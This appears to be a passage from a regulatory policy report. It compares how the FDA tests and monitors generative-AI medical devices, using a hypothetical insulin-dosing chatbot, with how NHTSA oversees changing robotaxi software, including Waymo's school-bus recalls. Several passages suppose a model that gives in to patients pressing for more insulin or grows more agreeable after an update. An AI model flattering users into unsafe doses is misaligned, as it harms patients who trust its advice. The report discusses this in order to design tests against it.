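| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Follow-up questions; a full list of possible diagnoses; settling on one too early |
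| Clinical proficiency | Handling quantities | Doses by weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Clear language, empathy, coercive wording and users' tendency to over-trust software |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Consistency over repeated runs, rephrased questions, reordered input and long conversations |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and literacy |
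| Agentic conduct | Planning and acting | Staying within safe limits, noticing tool errors and asking a person before irreversible steps |

Some of these elements, such as resistance to emotional manipulation, come close to alignment properties. Others are ordinary engineering checks.

The maker would fix the methods, scoring rules and pass marks before testing. The experts who score the answers should be independent of both the product maker and the model developer, and the FDA would expect the same independence of a language model used for scoring. Automated scoring can cover tens of thousands of conversations, more than any panel of doctors could read, but a scoring model can make the same mistakes as the model it grades. According to the FDA's summary of a November 2024 advisory meeting, Dr Badano, an agency scientist, raised a similar concern, saying that automated evaluation needs careful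 oversight to avoid leakage between models. Badano also warned that benchmarks can reward a model for fitting one particular set of data, and that expert review is costly and subjective.

The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks have weaknesses. The questions may have been in a model's training data, the best models may all score near the maximum, and the questions may not represent real patients. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether independent third parties could maintain the test data and carry out parts of the assessment. A third party that kept its questions secret would make it less likely that models had been trained on them, but it would have to replace the questions as models improved.

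For clinical confirmation the FDA describes five methods, in rising order of rigour and of patients' exposure to the device:

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on inputs from past patients.
2. In a shadow deployment, the device runs alongside live care, but its output does not reach the people giving or receiving that care.
3. In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
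4. In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the device's output on real cases.
5. In a prospective study, researchers follow people as they use the device, sometimes with a randomly assigned comparison group.

The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. When a question has no single correct answer, it suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". A device that only matched the median would still do worse than about half of clinicians. The agency also acknowledges that such studies may be too small for the usual measures of effectiveness, and asks how makers should decide how large to make them.

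### The insulin adviser on the grid

The insulin adviser directs the patient to act by recommending a dose. It does not act itself, because the patient gives the injection, but it would if the app controlled an insulin pump. Too much insulin can cause unconsciousness or death, and few patients could tell that a plausible dose was wrong, so the adviser belongs near the FDA's own example of basal insulin.

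The maker should place the model's explanations of the dose at the same high position on the grid. A conversation that starts with how insulin works can end with the patient asking for more of it, and a reply that endorses a few extra units directs the patient as much as the table does.

Nine of the ten elements then apply in full. The agentic element applies only in part, because the adviser calls a dosing table but does not plan a series of actions. If the table returns an error, the model must report the failure and not make up a dose.

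Tests of quantities would begin with units. American meters show glucose in milligrams per decilitre and many others use millimoles per litre, so a reading of 180 on the first scale is 10 on the second. Testers would give the adviser spoken readings in both units, readings from the day before, and readings the speaker corrects halfway through, then check which number reaches the table. They would repeat the tests with different accents and background noise. To test how the adviser handles emergencies, a simulated patient might mention sweating and confusion in passing while asking about lunch. To test whether it stays within its scope, the patient might argue for a higher dose over twenty turns, growing angrier.

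The test of about 30,000 conversations described earlier can show that fewer than one in 10,000 conversations goes wrong only if none of the test conversations fails. If the adviser endorses an unsafe dose once, supporting the same claim with the same confidence takes about 47,000 conversations, and if it does so twice, about 63,000.

Testers can run fewer conversations if they concentrate on those most likely to go wrong. If patients dispute the dose in one conversation in 50, and unsafe endorsements happen only then, a failure rate of one in 200 among disputes equals one in 10,000 overall. About 600 test disputes without a failure would then be enough. But this smaller number depends on both assumptions, and the maker can learn how often patients dispute a dose only from real use.

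For clinical confirmation, the maker could replay recorded calls between patients and diabetes nurses to check how well the model extracts readings. But a recorded patient cannot react to the adviser's replies, and a shadow deployment has the same limitation. Actors can react, but they already know what condition their character has. A prospective study in which a nurse checks each dose before the patient injects it would be prudent, because the consequences of an error are severe and the users are patients.

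Such a study would show whether patients give the right readings, understand the replies and inject the dose they were told to, but it could not show that failures are rare enough. If 300 patients talked to the adviser once a day for 30 days, and none of the 9,000 conversations contained an unsafe reply, the maker could rule out only failure rates above about one in 3,000. Even that is optimistic, because conversations with the same patient are not independent.

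The maker could also reduce the evidence the product needs by removing the free-form explanations, having the app repeat each reading for the patient to confirm, and showing the dose in fixed wording. The adviser would then look much more like UpDoc, but it would be less useful to a patient who wants to know why the dose has changed.

### Whether benchmarks predict results with real people

The Oxford study of 1,298 members of the public, described in the previous section, also tested triage, which means deciding how urgently to seek care and where. Participants read a medical scenario and chose among options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. The models chose correctly in 56.3 percent of cases on average when given the scenarios directly. People who used the models chose correctly in fewer than 44.2 percent of cases, no better than the control group.

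The models were very good at naming conditions when given the full scenario, which suggests that most of the failures to identify conditions came from the conversation between the person and the chatbot. People left out important details, and the models often mixed correct suggestions with incorrect ones that people could not tell apart. The models were also mediocre at triage, even without a human user. A benchmark of medical knowledge would have missed both problems, because a model can describe appendicitis correctly and still give wrong advice about how soon someone should go to hospital.

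The researchers also found that neither exam-style benchmarks nor conversations with patients simulated by another language model would have predicted these failures. This is a problem for any evaluation that relies on simulated conversations to reach a large sample, including the 30,000 for the insulin adviser. Simulated patients tend to give clear and complete accounts, while a real patient may forget to mention a second medicine.

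The study is limited as evidence about current products because its participants were not ill and its models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions and judge urgency more accurately, so the percentages are best read as results for the models tested. The study's point about method still applies, because a test without a human user cannot measure mistakes that arise between the user and the device, however capable the model is. This supports the FDA's plan to add clinical confirmation to benchmarking, and it suggests that retrospective evaluation and shadow deployment would not be enough on their own for products used by patients.

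### Objections to the testing scheme

The paper drew more than 500 comments. RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals, describes their advice as conflicting. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers, model developers and health systems, supports the idea of two axes but objects to much of the detail.

Its main criticism is that makers and FDA reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on the grid. It accepts that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive, but calls on the FDA to explain what does, with objective criteria and worked examples from different fields of medicine. It also warns against sharp boundaries, where a small change in how a device is described greatly changes its regulatory burden, and makers design to stay on the lighter side of the boundary instead of to reduce risk.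 These two aims conflict, because the more objective a criterion is, the easier it is to design around. The best compromise is probably a collection of worked examples, which the FDA has begun.

The Chamber also opposes treating a function as riskier simply because patients use it. It argues that a tool preparing information for a later appointment is very different from one recommending an immediate change of medication. That is correct, and the FDA could account for the difference on the consequences axis. But the Oxford results support some extra caution where no clinician sees the output.

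The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather test specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient, identifying treatments and recognising when a case needs urgent care. These tasks overlap heavily with the FDA's ten elements, so the dispute is mostly about what a good result proves. Examiners can infer a good deal about a doctor from a limited set of questions because they know roughly how human skills go together. They know much less about how a language model's skills go together, and a model may answer a hard question but fail an easy one. The argument on the FDA's side is that nobody can list every task for a device that accepts any question, so some inference from tested to untested cases is unavoidable. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some legal experts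 also question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

Lenz raises the more basic difficulty that the FDA does not discuss how to write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary. The maker writes these requirements at the start, and the pass mark should follow from them. For the insulin adviser, some are easy to state, such as never endorsing a dose above the table's figure. Defining how much reassurance is too much is much harder. Without a written requirement, the experts who score the answers would in effect set the standard while applying it.

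Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review pathways. UpDoc's clearance supports AdvaMed's position for products in which fixed software makes the decision. It is weak evidence about products whose model gives the medical advice itself, and the FDA would have no similar earlier device to compare them with.

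Innolitics argues that a study before sale tests only one version of the model in one group of patients, and that its cost can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. The company would instead gather most of the evidence by monitoring the device after sale, and the FDA has asked for comment on such an exchange. Monitoring would find failures that earlier tests did not cover. But the first sign of such a failure in the insulin adviser might be a patient in hospital, so the case for the exchange is much stronger for products low on the grid.

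Doctors' groups are more concerned with who does the testing. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for oversight in proportion to risk. A small clinic cannot run thousands of test conversations or find out how a model was trained, but the maker cannot test every setting. A clinic whose patients mostly speak a language that the maker hardly tested may be the first to notice that the device misunderstands them. Hall Render advises organisations that use such tools to do some validation of their own.

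## What happens when the model inside a medical device changes

A maker's application to the FDA describes one version of its device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that American regulation evaluates a device at a single point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. But software rarely stays the same, and a device built on another company's model can change even if the device's maker does nothing.

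### The normal rule

A maker that significantly changes a device after sale generally has to go back to the FDA. If the device has premarket approval, the maker files a supplement to the original application. If it has 510(k) clearance, the maker files a new 510(k) when the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use. The maker decides for itself whether a change meets this test and keeps its reasoning on file for inspectors. The FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes exempts changes that only strengthen cybersecurity or return the device to its cleared specification. It calls for a new 510(k) if the change creates a new risk of significant harm or significantly affects clinical performance.

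By this test, the insulin company can correct a spelling mistake in its app without telling the FDA. But if the developer's update makes the model start agreeing with patients who want more insulin, it creates a new risk of serious harm. The finished device then probably needs a new 510(k), even though the company has not changed its own code. The FDA took 85 days to clear UpDoc, and a company whose model changes several times a year could hardly go through that process each time.

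### Predetermined change control plans

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), such as the one the FDA cleared with UpDoc, lets a manufacturer make changes listed in advance without a new application. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. For a device with 510(k) clearance, the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* requires that the device be safe and effective without the planned changes and that it remain substantially equivalent to the earlier device it was compared with. The first requirement prevents a manufacturer from selling a deficient device on the promise of repairing it later. Under another provision of the U.S. Code, a company that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with a device that has a plan may use only the version that existed before any changes under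 the plan.

*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper on surgical technology, lists the three parts of a plan. The description of modifications names the changes. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop and test each change and which results count as a pass. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks.

Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, was retrained under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes the requirements. The retrained model had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and it could not do worse than the original in subgroups of patients. No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. These requirements suit a device that answers one question with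 a known correct answer.

The FDA's latest final guidance on plans for changes to AI-enabled devices dates from August 2025 and replaced a version from December 2024. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that it covers what a plan should contain, how the FDA reviews it, the maker's labelling and quality-system duties, and which changes still need a new application. The FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. The agency has also drafted guidance on plans for all types of device, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists finishing it among the FDA's priorities for 2026.

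Few AI-enabled devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found plans for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent, according to Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Of those plans, 72 percent reported all four features that the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher rate for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 percent. The two counts are hard to reconcile, because 28 is about two-thirds of Dabek's total for three years. The researchers may have defined a plan or an AI device differently. Many makers may see little need for a plan, since according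 to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on governing medical AI after sale, they generally lock their models once the device is on the market.

### When the model developer makes the change

A change control plan is designed for changes that the product maker controls. Fibresolve's maker could choose when to retrain the model and hold back a version that failed the tests. A company that pays to use another developer's general-purpose model has less control, because that developer decides what to change and may retire the old version on a fixed date. In its 2024 briefing paper, the FDA observed that generative devices may often use models "that are meant to change rapidly and often".

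This makes the description of modifications hard to write. The insulin company could put "the developer's next version" in its plan, but that covers any change, from better arithmetic to a greater tendency to agree with the patient. UpDoc's plan avoids the problem by not providing for a new language model.

If the new version fails the plan's tests and the developer switches off the old one, the device maker has no acceptable model left and must find another supplier or withdraw the product. Section 515C also fits this case poorly, probably because Congress had optional improvements in mind. The section requires a device to be safe and effective without the planned change, but a device whose model is being switched off will stop working without that change.

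A plan could still cover a new model if it specified the tests the model must pass instead of the change itself. Innolitics takes this view, describing a PCCP as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". The insulin company could then adopt any successor version that passed. This would be quick, and it would give the company a reason to build thorough tests. However, the FDA would have to accept that the tests could catch whatever a future model might do wrong. That is easier to accept for extracting glucose readings than for open conversation about insulin.

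The FDA leaves these matters open in its August 2026 discussion paper. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency distinguishes between changes started by the product maker, continuing evolution of the model, and updates by an outside developer. It asks which changes a maker could document in its quality system and which should wait for FDA authorisation, and how makers should detect and evaluate an outside developer's changes. Innolitics reports that the agency might have makers retest a modified device on the capabilities they tested before sale, possibly through a PCCP.

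### How much testing an update needs

Suppose the developer announces a new version, and the insulin company runs 3,000 independent test conversations in which the adviser never endorses an unsafe dose. The company can then be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If 10,000 patients each used the adviser once a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly ten unsafe endorsements a day. A version that fails once in 2,000 conversations on average would still have a 22 percent chance of completing the test without a failure.

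Nor would a clean result show that the new version is as good as the old one, since the two failure rates could lie anywhere below the limit. To compare more common errors, the company can count failures in both versions. Say the old model passes a wrong glucose reading to the dosing table in 1 percent of conversations and the new one does so in 2 percent. The number of test conversations for each version is roughly

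n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent. The figure 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, which means that it would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. Rarer errors take many more conversations.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Conversations per version |
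|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2 percent | about 2,300 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent | about 23,500 |
| 0.01 percent | 0.02 percent | about 235,000 |

The company can use fewer test conversations if it runs the same set through both versions and both tend to fail on the same ones. It can also focus the test on disputes about the dose. Even so, a test the company can afford could easily miss a doubling of the rarest and most dangerous failures.

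An announced update leaves time to compare the old and new versions. In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch unannounced changes. A nightly test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) even if the model never changed, and staff who had investigated a dozen of them might be slow to react to a real change. If the company responded only when the test failed two nights in a row, false alarms would fall to about one a year, and a lasting change that the test had an 80 percent chance of detecting each night would typically trigger a response within about three nights.

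But each night's test would need about 1,000 conversations to have that power against a rise from 1 to 2 percent, even if the company already knew the old rate precisely. Only automated scoring could handle that many conversations a night. If the scorer is also a general-purpose model, its developer may update it, and that update may set off the alarm even if the device's behaviour hasn't changed.

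Detecting that a model has changed is much easier than determining whether it has become more dangerous. A shift in the average length of replies might show within a few hundred conversations. The company could then start the full comparison, but patients would already be talking to the new version.

### Monitoring after sale

The FDA describes three ways of monitoring a generative device in use. The maker can periodically rerun its benchmarks and apply the original pass marks. Independent clinicians can review a sample of real conversations. Software can check for drift, such as a change in what patients ask or a gradual fall in performance. The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work.

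Repeating a benchmark can show that the model has changed, but the questions stay the same while the patients and their medicines change. Software for detecting drift might show that many patients have begun to mention a new insulin, but not whether the adviser's replies about it are right. A clinician can judge the replies but can read only a few, and which ones they read matters far more than how many. If 10,000 patients use the adviser daily and one conversation in 10,000 contains an unsafe endorsement, a clinician who reads 100 random conversations a day will find one about every 100 days. By then about 100 patients will have received such advice. If the clinician instead reads 100 conversations a day about disputed doses, and one in 200 of those goes wrong, they will find a failure about every two days.

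The FDA's older source of information is the adverse event report, which makers and others file after an injury or malfunction. *AEGIS* argues that this database cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because it is not a reportable event. A patient whose blood sugar runs slightly low for weeks after over-generous advice may never connect it to the advice. According to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the American Hospital Association wants the FDA to update the reporting system to capture problems such as unstable algorithms. RAPS's *Generative AI* reports that the FDA's outside advisers suggested in November 2024 that makers periodically review chat transcripts and that a central database collect errors.

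Hospitals can test a device on their own patients before adopting it and keep checking it afterwards, but many do not. Using a 2023 national survey of hospitals, Paige Nong and colleagues reported in Health Affairs in 2025 that 61 percent of hospitals using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, and 44 percent had checked them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to do these checks. The survey did not measure how well hospitals did them.

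A hospital can learn a lot from a good local check. When Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used sepsis model on their hospital's records in 2021, they found it missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. But the team could compare each prediction with what later happened to the patient. A conversation about insulin has no such clear outcome, and it takes place in the patient's home, where the hospital may not see it.

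Most of the groups want someone else to do more of the monitoring. In September 2025, the FDA asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. MedTech Dive reports that patients called for stronger reporting after sale, medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for that reporting, and device companies opposed universal monitoring requirements. In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, the companies' trade groups argue that the existing quality rule is sufficient. That rule requires makers to deal with complaints and correct faults, but it gives them little help when someone else makes a change that produces no complaint.

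### Less evidence before sale, more after

The FDA has asked for comment on accepting more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. The best argument for this exchange is the amount of data that monitoring could provide. If 10,000 patients used the adviser daily, they would have about 3.65 million conversations with it in a year, while a maker might manage 30,000 in testing. The conversations after sale would also be with real patients. Innolitics adds that any serious maker will monitor its product anyway. The exchange also has some support in law. For devices that need premarket approval, the U.S. Code (2010) requires the FDA to consider whether controls after sale could reduce the effectiveness data it asks for.

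That provision concerns effectiveness, not safety. An ineffective adviser mostly wastes patients' time, but by the time one is found to be dangerous, some patients have already been harmed. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar exchange in guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to go through with it in practice.

The FDA also may not be able to enforce its side of the exchange. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has told the agency to assess whether it needs new powers to oversee the performance of AI devices after sale. If it does need them, the FDA would be giving up evidence it can demand in return for evidence it can only request. Device companies oppose universal monitoring, so they may not provide that evidence voluntarily.

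The visibility of failures should probably count as much as their severity. If an app shows a patient the wrong exercise for a sore knee, the patient or a physiotherapist will probably notice within days. If the insulin adviser agrees slightly too readily, each reply sounds reasonable, and only someone who read many transcripts carefully would see the pattern. Monitoring is therefore a reasonable substitute for some of the exercise app's premarket evidence, but for the insulin adviser it can only supplement that evidence.

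### The TEMPO pilot

The FDA is already trying out such an exchange on a small scale in TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), its pilot for digital health devices. The pilot works alongside ACCESS, which started in July 2026 and is a Medicare payment programme for chronic conditions. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company may ask the agency not to enforce requirements such as premarket authorisation while the company collects data from ACCESS patients. The request can also cover federal rules on informed consent and ethics boards.

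Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA’s digital device pilot* reports that the FDA had chosen four companies for its digital health devices pilot by 21 August and plans to admit up to 40. Two of the four use generative AI. Cadence Solutions makes HypertensionOS, which helps doctors and nurses adjust blood pressure medication. Limbic provides telephone therapy in 20-minute sessions overseen by a clinician, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Medicare patients with depression or anxiety can therefore receive treatment worded by a generative model before the FDA has authorised the product. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated the effectiveness of the selected devices for these uses.

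The FDA excludes devices that could pose a serious risk to health from the pilot, so the insulin adviser would probably not qualify, even though diabetes is one of the eligible conditions. Whether automated therapy for depression poses a serious risk must depend heavily on how quickly the supervising clinician notices that a patient is getting worse. Companies may have to supply evidence of safety, performance goals, a plan for analysing the results, and interim reports, for example every six months. But ArentFox Schiff's *Staying on TEMPO* notes that the agency has not specified how much evidence a company needs to join the pilot. The FDA also expects companies to apply for authorisation eventually.

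The FDA suggests that the interim reports cover adverse events, new risks and progress against the timetable. Its examples do not include a change of the underlying model. If a developer replaced the model three months into the pilot, a six-month report could combine the results of two versions. A developer that later used those results to seek authorisation would have to show how much of the evidence came from the version it wanted to sell.

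## How NHTSA oversees vehicle software that keeps changing

A change control plan works because the FDA has already reviewed the device that the maker wants to change. NHTSA does not review ordinary vehicles before sale, so it has no approved version to compare with a new one. A company can send new driving software to thousands of cars without asking the agency first. NHTSA usually examines a change only after someone has reported a problem on the road.

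### Standards and self-certification

Under the Safety Act, NHTSA must write standards that are practicable, meet the need for motor vehicle safety and use objective terms. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's administrator, added in a January 2026 speech (*SAE Government/Industry Meeting*) that the standards need specific test procedures that others can replicate. In a brake test, for example, the tester applies a set force to the pedal and measures the stopping distance, and the carmaker can run the same test before it certifies the car.

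Morrison acknowledged that no federal standard covers the competence of an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task without human supervision within set conditions. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed letting cars omit the brake pedal if no human will ever drive them. These cars would have to stop within the same distance as other cars, but according to Covington (2026), the agency treats whether the software brakes at the right moment as a separate question. A car that meets the equipment standards can therefore go on public roads without NHTSA having tested its driving.

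The manufacturer chooses how to test a car against NHTSA's safety standards. It certifies the car when it builds it and does not certify it again when it updates the software. The Safety Act forbids manufacturers to knowingly disable equipment they installed to meet a standard, so an update that switched off a required warning light would be illegal. An update that made the car slower to detect cyclists would break no standard, and NHTSA could act only by treating the fault as a safety defect.

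### Crash reports

NHTSA's main source of information about automated driving is its Standing General Order of 2021. The order requires certain companies to report crashes involving an automated driving system (ADS) or a Level 2 system, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Before the order, the agency depended on news reports, the police or voluntary reports from companies.

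In 2025 NHTSA amended its crash-reporting order to drop some types of crash that had seldom led to follow-up. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a notice published on 31 July, reports that the agency still received reports under the amended order of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance between June and December 2025. By July 2026, the agency's contacts with companies had contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls.

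The order can lead quickly to an investigation. On 23 January 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told NHTSA that one of its cars had struck a child near a school in Santa Monica earlier that day, causing minor injuries. The formal report followed five days later, and the agency opened an investigation (NHTSA, 2026). In May it opened another into Avride, whose cars had crashed in Texas while changing lanes or responding to vehicles and obstacles ahead. Covington reports that investigators had reviewed footage along with the company's crash reports.

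But the order does not require a company to report software updates, near misses, traffic violations or how many miles its vehicles drive. If reported crashes double after an update, NHTSA cannot tell from the reports alone whether the new version is worse or the fleet drove twice as far.

### A recall from first report to remedy

When a manufacturer or NHTSA determines that a vehicle has a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify owners and provide a free remedy. For software defects, the remedy is often an over-the-air (wireless) update. The law still treats this as a recall, even though the owner does not have to take the car to a garage.

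Waymo's recall over school buses is a simple example of how NHTSA oversees changing software. Waymo develops its own driving software, owns the cars and runs the service, so it does not have to ask another company what changed.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm. Waymo's cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 the company released software that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, and most of the fleet was using it by mid-September. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars waiting for a school bus then drove on because their software determined that they were in its way. The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

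Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. The same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car with no safety operator drove around a stopped school bus near children getting off. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a news report and opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the NHTSA document that opened the evaluation, lists that one incident and no crashes. But Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

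Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal release schedule, and all the affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo assured the district in a 5 November letter that updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the correction.

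On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had developed a fix and whether it planned to file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). The new software had by then been running on every affected car for a week.

Waymo decided on a recall on 2 December and announced it three days later. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company considered its fixes sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. The filing on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles and listed 12 related citations and no collisions. Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them, so it had no repairs left to make or customers to notify.

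The filing still put the cause on the public record and gave NHTSA a specific remedy to check. On 6 November 2026 the agency closed its earlier evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo finished the update. Waymo replied that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

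Most of the incidents came after the update, but that is a poor measure of whether it helped. Only eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the update, while the period afterwards lasted almost a year, so incidents could have become less frequent even though most happened in the later period. To compare the two periods, NHTSA would need to know how often the cars encountered a stopped school bus in each.

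Some of the later incidents may also have had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, describes one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus. The car seems to have handled the bus properly until the assistant gave it the wrong answer, so correcting the August fault would not have prevented this incident.

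### What NHTSA could inspect

Once it has opened an investigation, NHTSA can demand a great deal. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter dated 3 December, it asked Waymo for:

- the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus
- the software version and exact location for every incident
- video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation until at least 30 seconds after it, including any part played by remote assistants
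- a reconstruction showing the car's planned path and its predictions about other road users, with an explanation of its decisions
- all related tests and analyses, including drafts
- every relevant software change since March 2020, and any that Waymo might make in the next 120 days

A company that refuses to answer NHTSA faces fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

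With these records, investigators could reconstruct individual failures and trace them to a release. But they had to rely on Waymo to explain how the system reached its decisions, and NHTSA's numbered requests did not include a copy of the software to test itself. The agency also asked too late to examine the August release or its correction before they reached the road. Its request about the next 120 days would give it warning of a change but no right to approve it.

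A recall can also begin before a fix exists. In 2026 Waymo recalled its software because cars might drive into standing water on faster roads. By 20 April all affected vehicles had received new maps and tighter weather restrictions while the company worked on a permanent remedy (NHTSA, 2026). In June Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis after several drove into closed freeway construction zones in San Francisco and Phoenix, and it restricted freeway driving while it developed the software, according to ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* describes two later recalls, one again over closed freeway lanes. Both came days after California barred the company's robotaxis from state freeways. Such restrictions are the quickest way to reduce a risk that has no fix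 yet, but they protect people only while they are in force.

### Exemptions that NHTSA can revise

NHTSA has more control when a vehicle does not meet the safety standards, for example because it has no manual controls. The manufacturer needs an exemption, which can cover up to 2,500 vehicles a year. One way to qualify is to show that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. Before granting an exemption, NHTSA must publish the application, take public comments and find that the exemption serves the public interest.

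In the past NHTSA seldom attached conditions to these exemptions, and any it did attach stayed the same for the life of the vehicle. In the July 2026 notice, the agency calls this approach "often impractical and inefficient" for automated vehicles. A service might start with slow trips in one small district and later cover a whole city at higher speeds. Conditions written for the first service would soon be out of date, but to write them for the later one, the agency would have to judge abilities that the software did not yet have.

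NHTSA's solution, first announced in June 2025, is to divide the conditions between the exemption and a separate operational authorisation. The exemption permanently requires the vehicles to remain under the agency's operational oversight, while the authorisation sets out what they may do now. NHTSA would issue the first authorisation with the exemption and could replace it later, for example when the manufacturer asks to expand its service or a safety problem appears.

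The agency modelled this on its exemptions for research and demonstrations, which covered more than 460 imported automated vehicles between 2016 and 2025. It has less experience with commercial services. Zoox, which makes a robotaxi without manual controls, applied for a commercial exemption in September 2025. NHTSA took comments until 10 April 2026 and had not decided by mid-2026, according to Covington.

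The table compares these authorisations with the FDA's predetermined change control plans.

| | FDA change plan | NHTSA operational authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Which products | Devices whose makers choose to submit a plan | Exempted automated vehicles for which NHTSA wants continuing oversight |
| What the regulator reviews first | Specific future changes and the tests they must pass | What the vehicles can do now, and where and how they may operate |
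| A change within the terms | The maker tests it and needs no new application | The maker can make it, unless NHTSA has added a condition about software releases |
| A change outside the terms | The maker may need a new application | The maker asks for a revised authorisation |
| Response to a new risk | The FDA uses its general powers over devices | NHTSA can also change the operating terms |

Unlike the FDA's plan, NHTSA's authorisation suits a maker that cannot predict its changes. But an authorisation mainly controls where and how a vehicle operates. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, without necessarily changing where or when the cars drove. A similar release for an exempted fleet might need no new authorisation unless NHTSA had added a condition requiring tests before each major update. The Waymo cars that passed the school buses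 would not have needed an authorisation, because most driverless cars in service keep their manual controls and meet the existing standards.

### Planned performance standards

NHTSA announced on 10 March 2026 that it would begin work on performance requirements for automated driving systems. The project, listed in the Unified Agenda as RIN 2127-AM99, would identify "behavioral competencies", or driving abilities that a system must have, along with tests for each. It would also set measures to predict and track safety on the road. The agency scheduled its first request for public comment for October 2026.

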